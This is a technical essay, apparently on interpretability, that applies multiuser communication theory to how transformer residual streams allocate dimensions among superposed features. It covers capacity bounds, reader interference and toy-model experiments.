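A radio receiver picks up thermal noise of a known strength. A transformer has no such noise. Without noise, width alone sets no limit, because the digits of a single exact real number could encode any number of messages. Shi and colleagues give the bound that applies once one fixes a precision. If each coordinate lies between −R and R, and readers can distinguish values that are δ apart, the number N of distinguishable messages satisfies

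$$\log_2 N \le d\,\log_2(1+2R/\delta).$$

Rounding error is probably too small to limit the channel's capacity in practice. If a model stores each of 768 coordinates in 16 bits, the vector can hold up to 12,288 bits. Specifying which 30 of a million features are active takes about 490 bits, and recording each one's strength in 8 bits adds 240. Any shortage must then come from the readers, which cannot decode an arbitrary code because they take dot products and apply simple functions. For a reader of one feature, the other features and the remainder ξ act as noise. Unlike thermal noise, ξ depends on the input, and it shrinks whenever a researcher identifies another feature.

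The stream therefore has no well-defined capacity in bits, but several results from multiuser theory don't need one, and these are the safest to transfer. The noise level doesn't affect which senders are oversized, the minimum overlap between directions, or how many senders per dimension each linear receiver can support at high power.

Normalisation, which the additive formula leaves out, acts somewhat like a power limit. It rescales the vector to a fixed length, so all writers share a fixed total power. If a component adds a perpendicular vector with three times the energy of everything else in the stream, every other signal reaches later readers at half its former size. In a radio network, each sender has its own limit, but one sender's power does not weaken another's signal. Doubling every write in a transformer would leave the normalised vector unchanged, so power matters only as a share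 of the total, which is the quantity the rule for oversized users depends on.

### Many readers of one vector

The residual stream is closer to an interference channel than to a multiple-access channel, because thousands of components read it and each needs only some of what it carries. Many messages also have several intended readers. *The Gaussian Multiuser Channel Capacity Region* (Cioffi, 2026) gives a framework for this more general case. Each sender divides its signal among messages meant for different subsets of receivers, and multiple-access and interference channels are special cases. The framework assumes that senders are independent and that receivers decode messages one after another, and neither assumption fits a transformer.

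The comparison with an interference channel also depends on the readers having limited computing power. All the heads in a layer read the same vector, so with unlimited computing power, every head could decode any message that one head could decode. The system would then behave like a multiple-access channel again, as in the earlier example of two sender-receiver pairs. When interference was as strong as the wanted signal, the two pairs had exactly the same sum capacity as two senders with one receiver.

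Readers differ in their read directions. For a neuron with read direction $r_i$, the strength of the path from a writer with direction $w_j$ is the virtual weight $r_i\cdot w_j$, which corresponds to h in the interference channel. In GPT-2 small, a head's value matrix reads only 64 dimensions, so a write in the other 704 doesn't affect what that matrix extracts. Interference alignment is also possible in principle, because two unwanted writes could fall on the same line within one head's 64 dimensions and on different lines within another's. The theory does not imply that training produces such arrangements.

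### Senders that cooperate and readers that compute

The multiple-access model assumes that "the encoders cannot talk to each other" (*Complexity and Second Moment of the Mathematical Theory of Communication*, 2021). But each component in a transformer reads what earlier layers wrote before it adds anything, so it can erase an old signal or adjust its own write to fit what is already there. This resembles dirty-paper coding, in which a sender that knows the interference in advance can avoid any loss of capacity. However, Costa's method needs a code that sender and receiver share. A single neuron computes one dot product and can change only the size of its write, since the direction is fixed. It is unclear how much a whole layer could gain this way, but the capacity limits for independent senders do not strictly bound a transformer.

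The senders are also correlated. For example, a French recipe activates features for French, food and lists of instructions at the same time. Correlation can make sharing the channel easier or harder. Features that rarely occur together can use opposite directions, as in the earlier two-feature example. Shi and colleagues add that features that often occur together may need separate directions, or may help reconstruct each other if their directions are positively aligned.

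Another difference is that a component computes a function of its input and doesn't need to recover every message. Suppose a neuron responds to any Romance language. It doesn't need to distinguish the French feature from the Spanish feature, and if the two shared a direction, one dot product would be enough. Their overlap would help this neuron but harm any component that has to tell the languages apart. *The Magic of Superposition* (2021) surveys wireless methods that use the same idea, in which devices transmit at the same time and frequency and the receiver uses the combined signal without separating it.

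Computing can also require more width than communicating. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) treats implementing logic on overlapping features as a separate problem from storing them. For certain families of yes/no tasks, a network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. A width sufficient for communication may therefore be too small for the model's computation.

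### When few senders are active

Standard capacity results assume that every sender is always transmitting and codes its message over many successive vectors. In the residual stream, most features are inactive on any given token, and the transformer writes a feature's value at a position without spreading it over a long code. Two newer channel models fit this better. Engineers developed them for networks of sensors and other devices that send short messages at unpredictable times. Both treat the d entries of one received vector as the whole block, so a feature direction corresponds to a codeword of length d.

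Chen, Chen and Guo (2016), in *Capacity of Gaussian Many-Access Channels*, studied n senders of which k are active on average. The receiver has to find out which ones are active as well as decode their messages. If each active sender has power p per dimension and the noise has variance 1, the number of bits each can send is, for large systems,

$$\frac{d}{2k}\log_2(1+kp)\;-\;\frac{H(k/n)}{k/n},$$

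where $H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event of probability q. The first term is an equal share of the sum capacity. The second is the cost of identifying the active senders.

One of their examples has k = d/4 and p = 10. For d = 768, the first term is 21.8 bits. Identification takes 3.2 bits per active sender with 768 possible senders, and 13.0 with 768² (about 590,000). With 768³ (about 450 million), it takes more than 21.8 bits, so an active sender cannot reliably send anything.

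A yes/no feature has no message apart from being active, so identification is the entire task. Chen and colleagues showed that the number of dimensions this takes is about

$$d \approx \frac{n\,H(k/n)}{\tfrac12\log_2(1+kp)}.$$

The numerator is the number of bits needed to specify the active set, and the denominator is the number of bits each dimension carries. With p = 10, the formula gives:

| Possible features (n) | Active features (k) | Dimensions needed |
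|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 47 |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | 120 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 193 |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | 201 |

Starting from a million possible features (n) with 30 active (k), doubling k takes more extra width than multiplying n by a thousand. The absolute widths do not apply to a transformer, because they are calculated for a fixed noise level, independent senders and the best possible decoder. The way width grows with n and k is more likely to carry over.

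These results also require the receiver to recover every sender's message without error, which becomes impossible as the number of senders grows if each has limited energy. Andreev, Rybin and Frolov (2025) explain why in *Unsourced Random Access*. Suppose n active senders each transmit one bit, and someone gives the receiver a list of all the bits with exactly one wrong. The receiver still has to find the error among n possibilities, and as n grows, a signal of fixed energy cannot carry enough information to locate it. The chance of recovering every bit therefore falls to zero. The alternative, counting errors separately for each sender, suits a transformer better because a reader can work well despite errors in parts of the stream it never uses.

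Polyanskiy's *A perspective on massive random-access* counts errors for a receiver that recovers the list of codewords sent, without learning who sent which. All senders choose their codewords from a shared codebook. This setup fits features that several components can write well, because a later component reads the feature's direction without any label for the head or neuron that wrote it. The problem is mathematically equivalent to noisy compressed sensing, which means recovering a vector of mostly zeros from fewer noisy measurements than the vector has entries.

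Polyanskiy compared methods for sending 100-bit messages through 30,000 dimensions with a 10% error rate per sender. The existing methods became very wasteful of energy as the number of active senders grew, including the one that treats other senders as noise, which corresponds to a matched filter. The main contribution to the theoretical error bound came from cases with one to three wrong messages when up to about 50 senders were active, but from cases where nearly all messages were wrong when there were more than about 170. If a transformer behaved similarly, crowding would cause isolated mistakes at first and then widespread failure. This is speculative because the calculation assumes random codes and a decoder that compares whole sets of messages.

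Another weak point is the assumption that senders transmit independently. Andreev and colleagues note that a simpler random-access system can perform much worse with correlated transmissions than a model with independent senders suggests. Similarly, if features become active in groups, the most crowded tokens could have far more active features than the average token.

### Six predictions

No published work appears to use multiuser capacity to derive how a transformer divides its residual stream. Shi and colleagues' survey of neural superposition explicitly excludes superposition coding, a communication technique that layers several messages in one signal. Some related work uses other parts of information theory. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses entropy to estimate how many neurons a network would need to carry its features without interference. A network with 1,000 features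 might need only 50 neurons if most features are rarely active. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes "feature channel coding", in which features use overlapping sets of neurons. *Lost in Transmission* attributes some reasoning failures to limited bandwidth in attention heads. This limit concerns communication between token positions, not the sharing of dimensions at one position.

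The following predictions are therefore inferences by analogy. They also assume that training pushes a model to use the stream efficiently, which no theorem guarantees.

1. Strong senders get dimensions of their own. In a stream with 768 dimensions and 100,000 features, an oversized feature needs more than 1/768 of the total power, which is about 130 times the average. Power here counts both how often a feature is active and how large it is when active. A feature could also earn a dimension by being important. Sundaresan and Padakandla describe a twin problem in which each sender has a required rate and the system minimises total power. The oversized senders are then those whose required rate is more than 1/d of the total, so a feature that the model must know precisely could qualify even if its writes would otherwise be small. The prediction is about features and neurons. A strong attention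 head can spread its output over several dimensions.

2. The remaining senders spread their energy evenly over the remaining dimensions. If sender i has power $p_i$, the matrix $\sum_i p_i w_i w_i^{\mathsf T}$ should have equal eigenvalues there. This is hard to test because random directions nearly satisfy it already. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, measured the interference left by the best linear reader for random directions, with between 4.5 and 85 features per dimension. It was within 0.05% of the theoretical minimum in every case. A trained model that comes close to the minimum may therefore have learned nothing about arranging its features. Low overlap also fits rival theories. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, views the stream as a sum of symbolic pairs, such as a grammatical role and the word that fills it, and this account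 also works best with nearly perpendicular directions.

3. Writers avoid readers they do not address. This follows from the interference channel, and a channel with only one receiver would give no reason for it. A suitable measure is Wang's coupling coefficient, $C=\|RW\|/(\|R\|\,\|W\|)$, where W is the writer's matrix, R is the reader's, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine between the write direction and the read direction. If the orientations are random, C² averages exactly 1/d. Avoidance would appear as many pairs well below that level. Complete avoidance is impossible, because thousands of neurons read from the stream and their read directions leave few or no dimensions free.

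4. Readers are interference-aware. The MMSE receiver is again the best linear reader. Without noise and with equal powers, it points along $\Sigma^{-1}w_i$ for feature i, where $\Sigma=\sum_j w_j w_j^{\mathsf T}$. Borobia and colleagues identify this as the Capon beamformer, a classical method for combining signals from several sensors. When the reader's output for feature i has a gain of 1, the squared interference from the other features adds up to $1/h_i-1$, where $h_i=w_i\cdot\Sigma^{-1}w_i$. As with optimal CDMA signatures, this reader points the same way as the matched filter if the energy is already spread evenly, so the prediction only has content where it is uneven. A test also has to compare directions, because lower error is not enough. Shi and colleagues calculate that for evenly spread features with independent, equally variable values, the best linear readout has n/d times less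 squared error than a plain matched read. All of that gain comes from scaling down the output, without any change of direction.

5. The limit depends mainly on how many features are active together. Adding rare features should cost little, while tokens that activate many features at once should produce more errors. How fast the required width grows with k depends on the reader. With the best sparse decoders, it grows roughly in proportion to k, but for a single linear map that has to recover every feature, the growth is close to k², according to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Which features occur together should matter as well, because a model can give overlapping directions to features that rarely meet.

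6. Extra width helps most when the stream is crowded. With random directions and 60 other features active at equal strength, doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 lowers the typical interference in a matched read from 28% of the signal to 20%. With six others active, it only lowers it from 9% to 6%. If every feature already has its own dimension, more width does nothing to reduce interference. Testing this in a standard transformer is difficult because widening the stream also enlarges every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model could improve for that reason alone. *Residual Matrix Transformers* (2025) presents an architecture that replaces the stream's vector with a matrix, so that researchers can enlarge the stream while holding the model's size and its computation per example constant.

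## How many features can share the stream before readers confuse them?

The number of features that can share the stream depends on how the readers work and how often they may fail. A reader that takes one dot product starts confusing features at a much lower number than one that searches for the few active features that best explain the whole vector. Even when a stream's typical contents are easy to read, there can be rare combinations of features that no dot product reads correctly.

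### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose a model stores a million yes/no features along random directions in a stream of width d = 4,096, and k of them are active at strength 1. A matched read, along a feature's own direction, returns 1 if that feature is active, plus interference from the other active features. Overlaps between random directions have variance 1/d, so the interference from k active features has a standard deviation of about √(k/d).

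The reader can decide whether a feature is present by setting a threshold at half the signal. With k = 40, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.099, so an absent feature crosses the threshold only if its interference exceeds five standard deviations. If the interference follows a bell curve, this happens with a probability of about 2 in 10 million, or an expected 0.2 false alarms across the million features.

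| Active features (k) | Standard deviation of interference | Expected false alarms | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.2 | almost 0 |
| 60 | 0.12 | 18 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 690 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 11,800 | 2 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 55,000 | 22 |

At k = 400, fewer than 1% of the features that cross the threshold are really active. Raising the threshold to the full signal would cut the false alarms to about 690 but also miss half of the active features.

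Over many tokens, a neuron that reads only one feature has the same ratio of correct firings to false alarms as a scan of a million features, which no component in a transformer performs. If all features are equally common, the neuron fires correctly about three times for every false alarm at k = 60, but has about seven false alarms for every correct firing at k = 100.

To keep the error rate of a read constant, the width has to grow in proportion to k, the number of active features. A stream with 400 active features therefore needs 40,960 dimensions to match the error rate of a stream with 40 active features and 4,096 dimensions.

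Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turned this kind of estimate into a theorem. Fix any k active features in advance, with strengths of at most 1, and draw all the directions at random. Without noise, every matched read is then within ε of the correct value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

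For k = 40, a million features, ε = ½ and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 6,100 dimensions, while the bell-curve estimate gives about 5,300. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, Vompa found that the bell-curve estimate was close to the true failure rate when failures were rare.

Both calculations assume that a feature's direction is unrelated to which other features tend to occur with it. Training could instead give features that often occur together more similar directions than chance would, or less similar ones. Vompa describes the link between the theorem and real language models as speculative.

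### When every combination has to work

Interference is much worse when the active features are the ones that overlap most with the direction a component reads. In the example above, suppose the 40 active features are those, out of a million, with the largest positive overlaps with some absent feature. Together they would produce a reading of about 2.6 for it, while the feature itself would produce only 1. Such a combination is extremely unlikely to occur by chance, but someone designing inputs to cause false readings could search for one.

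*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* bounds the stream width needed to keep readers from confusing features. Each of the n features has one fixed linear reader, which must recover the feature's strength to within ε for every combination of up to k active features with strengths between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, a width of order $k^2\log n$ is enough, and a width of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ is necessary.

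The proof that $k^2\log n$ dimensions are enough uses random directions and matched reads. With at most k active features, interference stays below ε if no two directions overlap by more than ε/k. For any one pair, the chance of a larger overlap is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2k^2}$. There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the chance that any of them overlaps too much is less than $n^2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2k^2}$. This is below 1 when d exceeds $4k^2\ln(n)/\varepsilon^2$, so some choice of directions must work. With 40 active features out of a million and ε = ½, this requires about 350,000 dimensions, 86 times the width at which typical combinations were readable.

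The lower bound has to cover every possible choice of read and write directions. Its proof starts from the n-by-n table of all dot products $r_i\cdot w_j$ between read and write directions. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. Since all the vectors have d entries, the table's rank, which is its number of independent rows, is at most d. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Call two features confusable if the read for either one picks up the other with a strength above ε/k.
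2. No read can pick up 2k other features that strongly. At least k of them would push the reading the same way, and activating those k would give an absent feature a reading above ε in size.
3. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a square table with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. For a group of g features with no confusable pair, the rank is at least of order $(k^2/\log k)\log g$. If d is smaller than that, every group of g features contains a confusable pair.
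4. Set g = n/(4k + 1) and draw a link between every two confusable features. Turán's theorem, a classic result in graph theory, gives the minimum number of links in a network where every group of g points includes a linked pair. Here that minimum is so large that some read must pick up at least 2k other features, which step 2 ruled out. So d cannot be that small.

This result describes how the required width grows but does not give a number for a particular model, because the proof leaves its constants unspecified. The proof also requires n to be greater than 5k³/ε², which is about 1.3 million features for k = 40 and ε = ½, slightly more than in the example.

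Adding a threshold or a ReLU after the dot product does not change the growth. The paper proves the same lower bound for yes/no features that a reader only has to classify correctly. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, the ReLU reader did well only on average. It failed whenever both features were active, and the theorem allows no failures.

In the worst case, learned directions can support fewer active features than random ones. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released sets of directions, most of them from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a model's internal vectors into sparsely active features. They calculated how many features can be active before there is at least one that no linear reader with a threshold can read. In all 40 sets, this point came 4 to 40 active features earlier than for random directions in the same number of dimensions.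 The measure depends on the least readable feature and the worst combination of feature strengths, so it does not show that typical reads also fail earlier.

### Which directions have to be nearly perpendicular

The proof above uses only dot products between one feature's read direction and another feature's write direction. The write directions can overlap heavily with each other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* demonstrates this with a construction that starts from nearly perpendicular unit vectors $c_1,\dots,c_n$ and two more, a and b. With one choice of its parameters, the directions are

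$$w_i = c_i + 3a,\qquad r_i = c_i + 3b.$$

Any two write directions now have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two read directions, but a feature's own read and write directions have a cosine of only 0.1. Each read direction still isolates its own feature, because $r_i\cdot w_i$ is about 1 and $r_i\cdot w_j$ is about 0 for every other feature $j$. So a high cosine between two write directions is not enough to show that a model confuses the two features.

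Such an extreme arrangement would have disadvantages in a transformer. The paper's guarantee would require 256 times as much width as it does for a matched read. With 40 active features, the shared parts would also sum to a vector of length 120, while the parts that distinguish the features would sum to a vector of length about 6. Normalisation would then shrink the distinguishing part to about a twentieth of its usual size.

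Letting read directions differ from write directions does not lower the minimum average interference either. Borobia and colleagues proved a version of the Welch bound that covers any pairing of read and write directions. If each read returns its own feature at full strength, the average squared interference between two features is at least the square of the original Welch bound.

### Readers that search for the active features

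A reader can also estimate all the features together. Basis pursuit, a method from compressed sensing, finds the set of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values that would produce the observed vector. This solution tends to have few active features. With suitable write directions, a width of order $k\log(n/k)$ is enough for basis pursuit to recover every combination of k active features out of n exactly.

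Directions are suitable if no sparse combination of them nearly cancels out. Random directions have this property with high probability, but wide angles between pairs do not guarantee it. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. These add up to zero, so no reader can distinguish all three features being active from none being active.

| Reader | Combinations that must work | Order of the width | Growth from k = 40 to k = 400, with n = 1,000,000 |
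|---|---|---|---|
| Matched reads, random directions | Almost all | k log n | 10 times |
| Any fixed linear reads | All | From (k²/log k) log(n/k) to k² log n | 48 to 100 times |
| Sparse optimisation | All | k log(n/k) | 8 times |

Sparse optimisation usually takes many steps, while a neuron computes only one dot product and one nonlinear function. As Vompa notes, other researchers have proved that transformers can run such iterative methods across their layers. How far trained language models do so is unknown.

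Researchers can use iterative readers to study a model. Vompa replaced the vectors at one layer of Qwen3-4B, an open language model, with reconstructions that used at most 32 features each. With a one-step sparse autoencoder, the model's loss rose by 0.100 from a baseline of 1.983. With matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the best-fitting feature and subtracts it, the loss rose by 0.041. A different iterative method did worse than the one-step reader when it ran for 8 or 16 steps, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. Vompa's explanation is that a few features in language models are much stronger than the rest, and matching pursuit removes those first. The lower loss shows a better reconstruction, but it doesn't prove that the method found the features the model uses.

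### Bits per dimension

We can compare these readers by counting bits. Specifying which 40 of a million features are active takes about 640 bits, or 0.16 bits per dimension in a stream of width 4,096. For 400 active features, it takes about 5,100 bits, or 1.24 per dimension. Both rates are far below the precision bound, which is 16 bits per dimension for 16-bit numbers.

Matched reads can extract only a small part of that. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) analyses networks that store a sequence of symbols as a sum of random vectors. To read one position, the network takes the dot product with each symbol's vector and picks the largest. The ratio of signal to interference is √(d/k), the inverse of the standard deviation in the false-alarm example. The network can recover at most about 0.4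 bits per dimension with an alphabet of 27 symbols, and slightly more than 0.5 with very large alphabets. These maxima occur when the vector stores so many symbols that many individual readings are wrong. Training the encoding and decoding directions instead of drawing them at random did not improve the network's performance.

CDMA theory gives a similar figure. If each of k senders has a signal-to-interference ratio of d/k and the receiver treats the other senders as noise, their total rate is $\frac{k}{2d}\log_2(1+d/k)$ bits per dimension, which never exceeds 0.72. A stream with 400 active features out of a million would need 1.24 bits per dimension, so matched reads would be unreliable at any threshold.

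Better decoders recover more information from each vector but need much more computation. *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues, 2023) compared ten methods on vectors with 500 dimensions. The best ones combined sparse optimisation with successive cancellation and reached 1.26 to 1.40 bits per dimension, depending on the size of the alphabet. They needed several orders of magnitude more operations than matched reads. Linear reads that took the overlaps into account helped with an alphabet of 5 symbols but hardly at all with 100. Subtracting all the other decoded symbols at once helped only while most of them were correct.

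Real language models can reach similar densities when the whole network acts as the decoder. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze several models and searched for a single input vector for each text that would make the model reproduce it. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with a stream of width 4,096, one vector was enough for texts of up to 1,568 tokens. On average, the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 4,900 bits, or 1.2 bits per dimension. Three older Pythia models reached only 0.4 to 0.5 bits per dimension. These figures are much higher than what one head or neuron could extract in a single read, because the search tailored each vector to its text and the model read it through all its layers while producing hundreds of tokens.

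### Storing features and computing new ones

Combining stored features into new ones takes more width than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* studies networks that receive a list of feature pairs and compute, for each pair, whether both features are active. Let n′ be the number of pairs, and so the number of new features. If only a few new features are active at once, a width of order log n′ is enough to store them, but a network that can compute any such list needs a width of at least order √(n′ log n′).

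The lower bound comes from counting the orders in which the same n′ outputs can appear. There are n′! of them, and the network's parameters must specify which one it produces, which takes about n′ log₂ n′ bits. A network with a fixed number of d-by-d matrices and a fixed number of bits per parameter can store only on the order of d² bits, so d² must be at least of order n′ log n′. For a million outputs, specifying the order takes about 18.5 million bits. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, so it would need slightly more than one bit per entry to store the order.

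The paper also describes a network whose width, of order √n′ log n′, is close to the bound. For features that feed into few outputs, it assigns each output a random group of neurons and sends both of that output's inputs to that group. Each neuron subtracts 1 from what it receives, so it stays at zero when one input is active and fires when two are. Later steps remove the errors caused by overlapping groups. The network is exact when at most two input features are active. Allowing k active features multiplies the width by a factor of order $k2^k\log n$, which would be impractically large for k = 40. It is unknown whether a better construction could avoid this.

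The bound also applies only to an architecture that must be able to compute every version of the task. Shi and colleagues point out that a network built for one fixed task can be much smaller. One construction computes the AND of every pair of n features with a width that grows roughly as √n, even though there are about n²/2 outputs.

For an architecture that has to be flexible, the number of features it can store grows exponentially with its width d, but the number it can compute grows only as d²/log d. At a width of 4,096, d²/log₂ d is about 1.4 million, ignoring constant factors. If similar limits apply to trained transformers, they will run out of parameters for computing new features long before they run out of directions for storing them.

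## Do trained networks ration dimensions among features as predicted?

Nobody has a full list of the features in a large language model, so researchers study how networks divide up dimensions by training small networks on features the researchers choose. Communication theory predicts that the strongest features get their own dimensions and the others spread evenly over the remaining dimensions. One toy network follows this rule closely when features are rare. In another, which uses a ReLU, even very strong features can share dimensions. In networks trained on word statistics from real text, related features cluster instead of spreading out.

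### A network with too few dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to pass n feature values through d dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network computes $x = Wf$, where column $w_i$ of W is the direction of feature i, and estimates the features as $\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}x + b)$. Each estimate is a matched read plus an offset, followed by a ReLU. Training minimises

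$$L = \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,(f_i-\hat f_i)^2 .$$

The experimenters vary the sparsity and importance of features. Sparsity, $S$, is the probability that a feature is zero; a nonzero feature's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Importance, $I_i$, is the weight of feature $i$'s error in the loss.

The network gave some features their own dimension, made others share, and dropped the rest by shrinking their directions to almost nothing. To find out when each happens, the researchers trained networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and varied how often each feature was active from 100% of the time to 1%. The best arrangement changed abruptly at certain boundaries.

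Comparing expected losses shows roughly where one boundary lies. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active, and suppose the second feature has importance I, at most 1, while the first has importance 1. If the network drops the second feature and always outputs its average, the loss is $I(p/3-p^2/4)$. If it gives the features opposite directions and uses no offset, it errs only when both are active. Each estimate is then off by the smaller of the two values, for a loss of $(1+I)\,p^2/6$. Sharing is better when

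$$p < \frac{4I}{2+5I}.$$

Two equally important features should share a dimension if each is active less than 57% of the time. If one is ten times as important as the other, the limit falls to 16%. Features active 1% of the time should share even if one is almost 200 times as important as the other.

In a larger experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed close to ½ over a wide range of sparsity. The features had formed pairs, each on its own axis, with the two features in a pair pointing in opposite directions. Doubling the width doubled the number of features the network stored.

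### Each feature's share of a dimension

Feature capacity measures the fraction of a dimension that a feature effectively has to itself:

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_{j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The sum includes feature i itself, so $C_i$ is 1 when no other direction overlaps $w_i$. For directions of length 1, the common arrangements give:

- In an opposite pair, each feature overlaps the other fully, so C = 1/(1 + 1) = ½.
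- In a triangle, each feature has an overlap of −½ with two others, so C = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔.
- In a pentagon, each feature has overlaps of 0.309 with two neighbours and −0.809 with the two features farther away. The squares of these four overlaps add up to 1.5, so C = 1/2.5 = ⅖.

In all three cases, the capacity is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features sharing them. Elhage and colleagues also found tetrahedra (¾) and square antiprisms, in which eight features share three dimensions (⅜).

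Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, proved that the capacities can never add up to more than d. Their argument uses the n-by-n table of dot products $w_i\cdot w_j$:

1. The capacity $C_i$ is the squared cosine between column i of the table and the i-th coordinate axis of n-dimensional space.
2. Since the directions have only d entries, all the columns lie in a subspace V of at most d dimensions.
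3. No vector in V can have a larger squared cosine with an axis than the squared length of that axis's projection onto V.
4. Over all n axes, those squared lengths add up to the dimension of V, which is at most d.

The sum equals d if and only if the features split into groups in perpendicular subspaces and each group forms a tight frame within its own subspace.

This limit has a close counterpart in the theory of linear receivers. If features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a matched read of feature i has a signal-to-interference ratio of $b_i = C_i/(1-C_i)$, so $C_i = b_i/(1+b_i)$. The effective bandwidth of a sender with the best linear receiver has the same formula, and the sum of the effective bandwidths also cannot exceed d.

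### When sharing pays

If extra capacity never increases the loss, training should use all d dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues derived the best allocation from the marginal value of capacity, which is how much the loss falls when a feature gets slightly more of a dimension. Features that share dimensions must all have the same marginal value, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would reduce the loss. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal value is still above that common level at a capacity of C = 1, and the network drops it if its marginal value is below that level even at C = 0.

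They worked this out for a network that computes a weighted sum of squares, $y=\sum_i v_i f_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The network adds up the squares of d neurons' inputs, and its average squared error is

$$L=(\kappa-1)\sum_i(\lVert w_i\rVert^2-v_i)^2+2\sum_{i\ne j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 .$$

The first term measures how far each feature's own contribution is from its correct weight, and the second measures interference. Kurtosis, κ, is the average of $f_i^4$ and measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. It is 3 for a bell curve. For a feature that is nonzero with a small probability p, and then uniform between two opposite values, it is 1.8/p, so rarer features have higher kurtosis and interference matters less.

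After the network chooses the best lengths for its directions, the marginal value of capacity is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i}=2\left(\frac{(\kappa-1)\,v_i}{2+(\kappa-3)\,C_i}\right)^2 .$$

If κ is above 3, the marginal benefit of increasing $C_i$ falls as $C_i$ grows, so dividing a dimension among several features can help. If κ is below 3, the marginal benefit rises, and the best allocation gives whole dimensions to the d most important features and nothing to the rest. A feature whose values are uniformly distributed when it is active has κ above 3 if it is active less than 60% of the time.

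Setting the expression in brackets equal to a constant λ for all sharing features gives

$$C_i=\frac{(\kappa-1)\,v_i/\lambda-2}{\kappa-3},$$

cut off at 0 and 1, with λ chosen so that the capacities add up to d.

### How closely this matches the rule for oversized users

As features become very rare, κ grows without limit and the formula approaches $C_i=\min(1,\,v_i/\lambda)$, so each feature's share is proportional to its importance but capped at one dimension. This is the rule for oversized users, with importance in place of power. If one feature is V times as important as each of the other n − 1, it gets its own dimension when V reaches (n − 1)/(d − 1). A user V times as powerful as each of the others becomes oversized at the same threshold.

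For less rare features, a dimension is easier to earn, but so is being dropped. With 100,000 features and 768 dimensions, the toy model gives these thresholds for a feature whose importance differs from the rest:

| Kurtosis (κ) | How often each feature is active | Dropped below this relative importance | Own dimension above this relative importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.97 | 4.4 |
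| 100 | 1.8% | 0.73 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 0.21 | 104 |
| No limit | Almost never | 0 | 130 |

The geometry also matches that of an optimal CDMA system. Features with a whole dimension to themselves are perpendicular to all others, and the features that share dimensions form one large tight frame, as the remaining senders do in CDMA.

The two problems still differ. CDMA theory maximises a total rate to which every sender contributes, so it gives no reason to drop weak senders. A network that minimises squared error, however, may reduce its error by dropping some features. Power is a limit that engineers impose on a sender, whereas importance is a weight in the loss, and the network sets how strongly it writes each feature. The toy network has no background noise, so all its errors come from interference and from giving features the wrong weights.

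The two theories also give different reasons why sharing works. CDMA senders reach capacity by transmitting values that follow a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. At that kurtosis, the toy network gains nothing from sharing. It relies on features being rare, whereas the CDMA receiver uses long error-correcting codes to separate the signals.

### Where ReLU networks depart from the rule

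The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained also used their dimensions efficiently, but they formed many small groups, such as pairs and triangles, instead of one large tight frame. Both arrangements can spread energy evenly, so multiuser capacity theory gives no reason to prefer either. The ReLU makes a difference because it removes negative interference whenever only one feature is active. Small groups that are perpendicular to each other also limit how many features can interfere with any one read.

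Important features do not always get their own dimension in these networks. Scherlis and colleagues trained the ReLU model with six features in three dimensions and found that a feature could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. Under the oversized-user rule, 2.5 times the others' importance should have been enough for it to get its own. It could still share probably because a rarely active partner in the opposite direction interferes with it very little. With five dimensions instead of three, a feature this important no longer shared.

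Features that are active more often get a larger share of the dimensions, as predicted. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, and got a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more frequent, the others moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, until the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the rare feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies how networks divide dimensions among many equally important features that fire at different rates. It distinguishes partial representation, in which features overlap and the network still drops some of them, from full representation.

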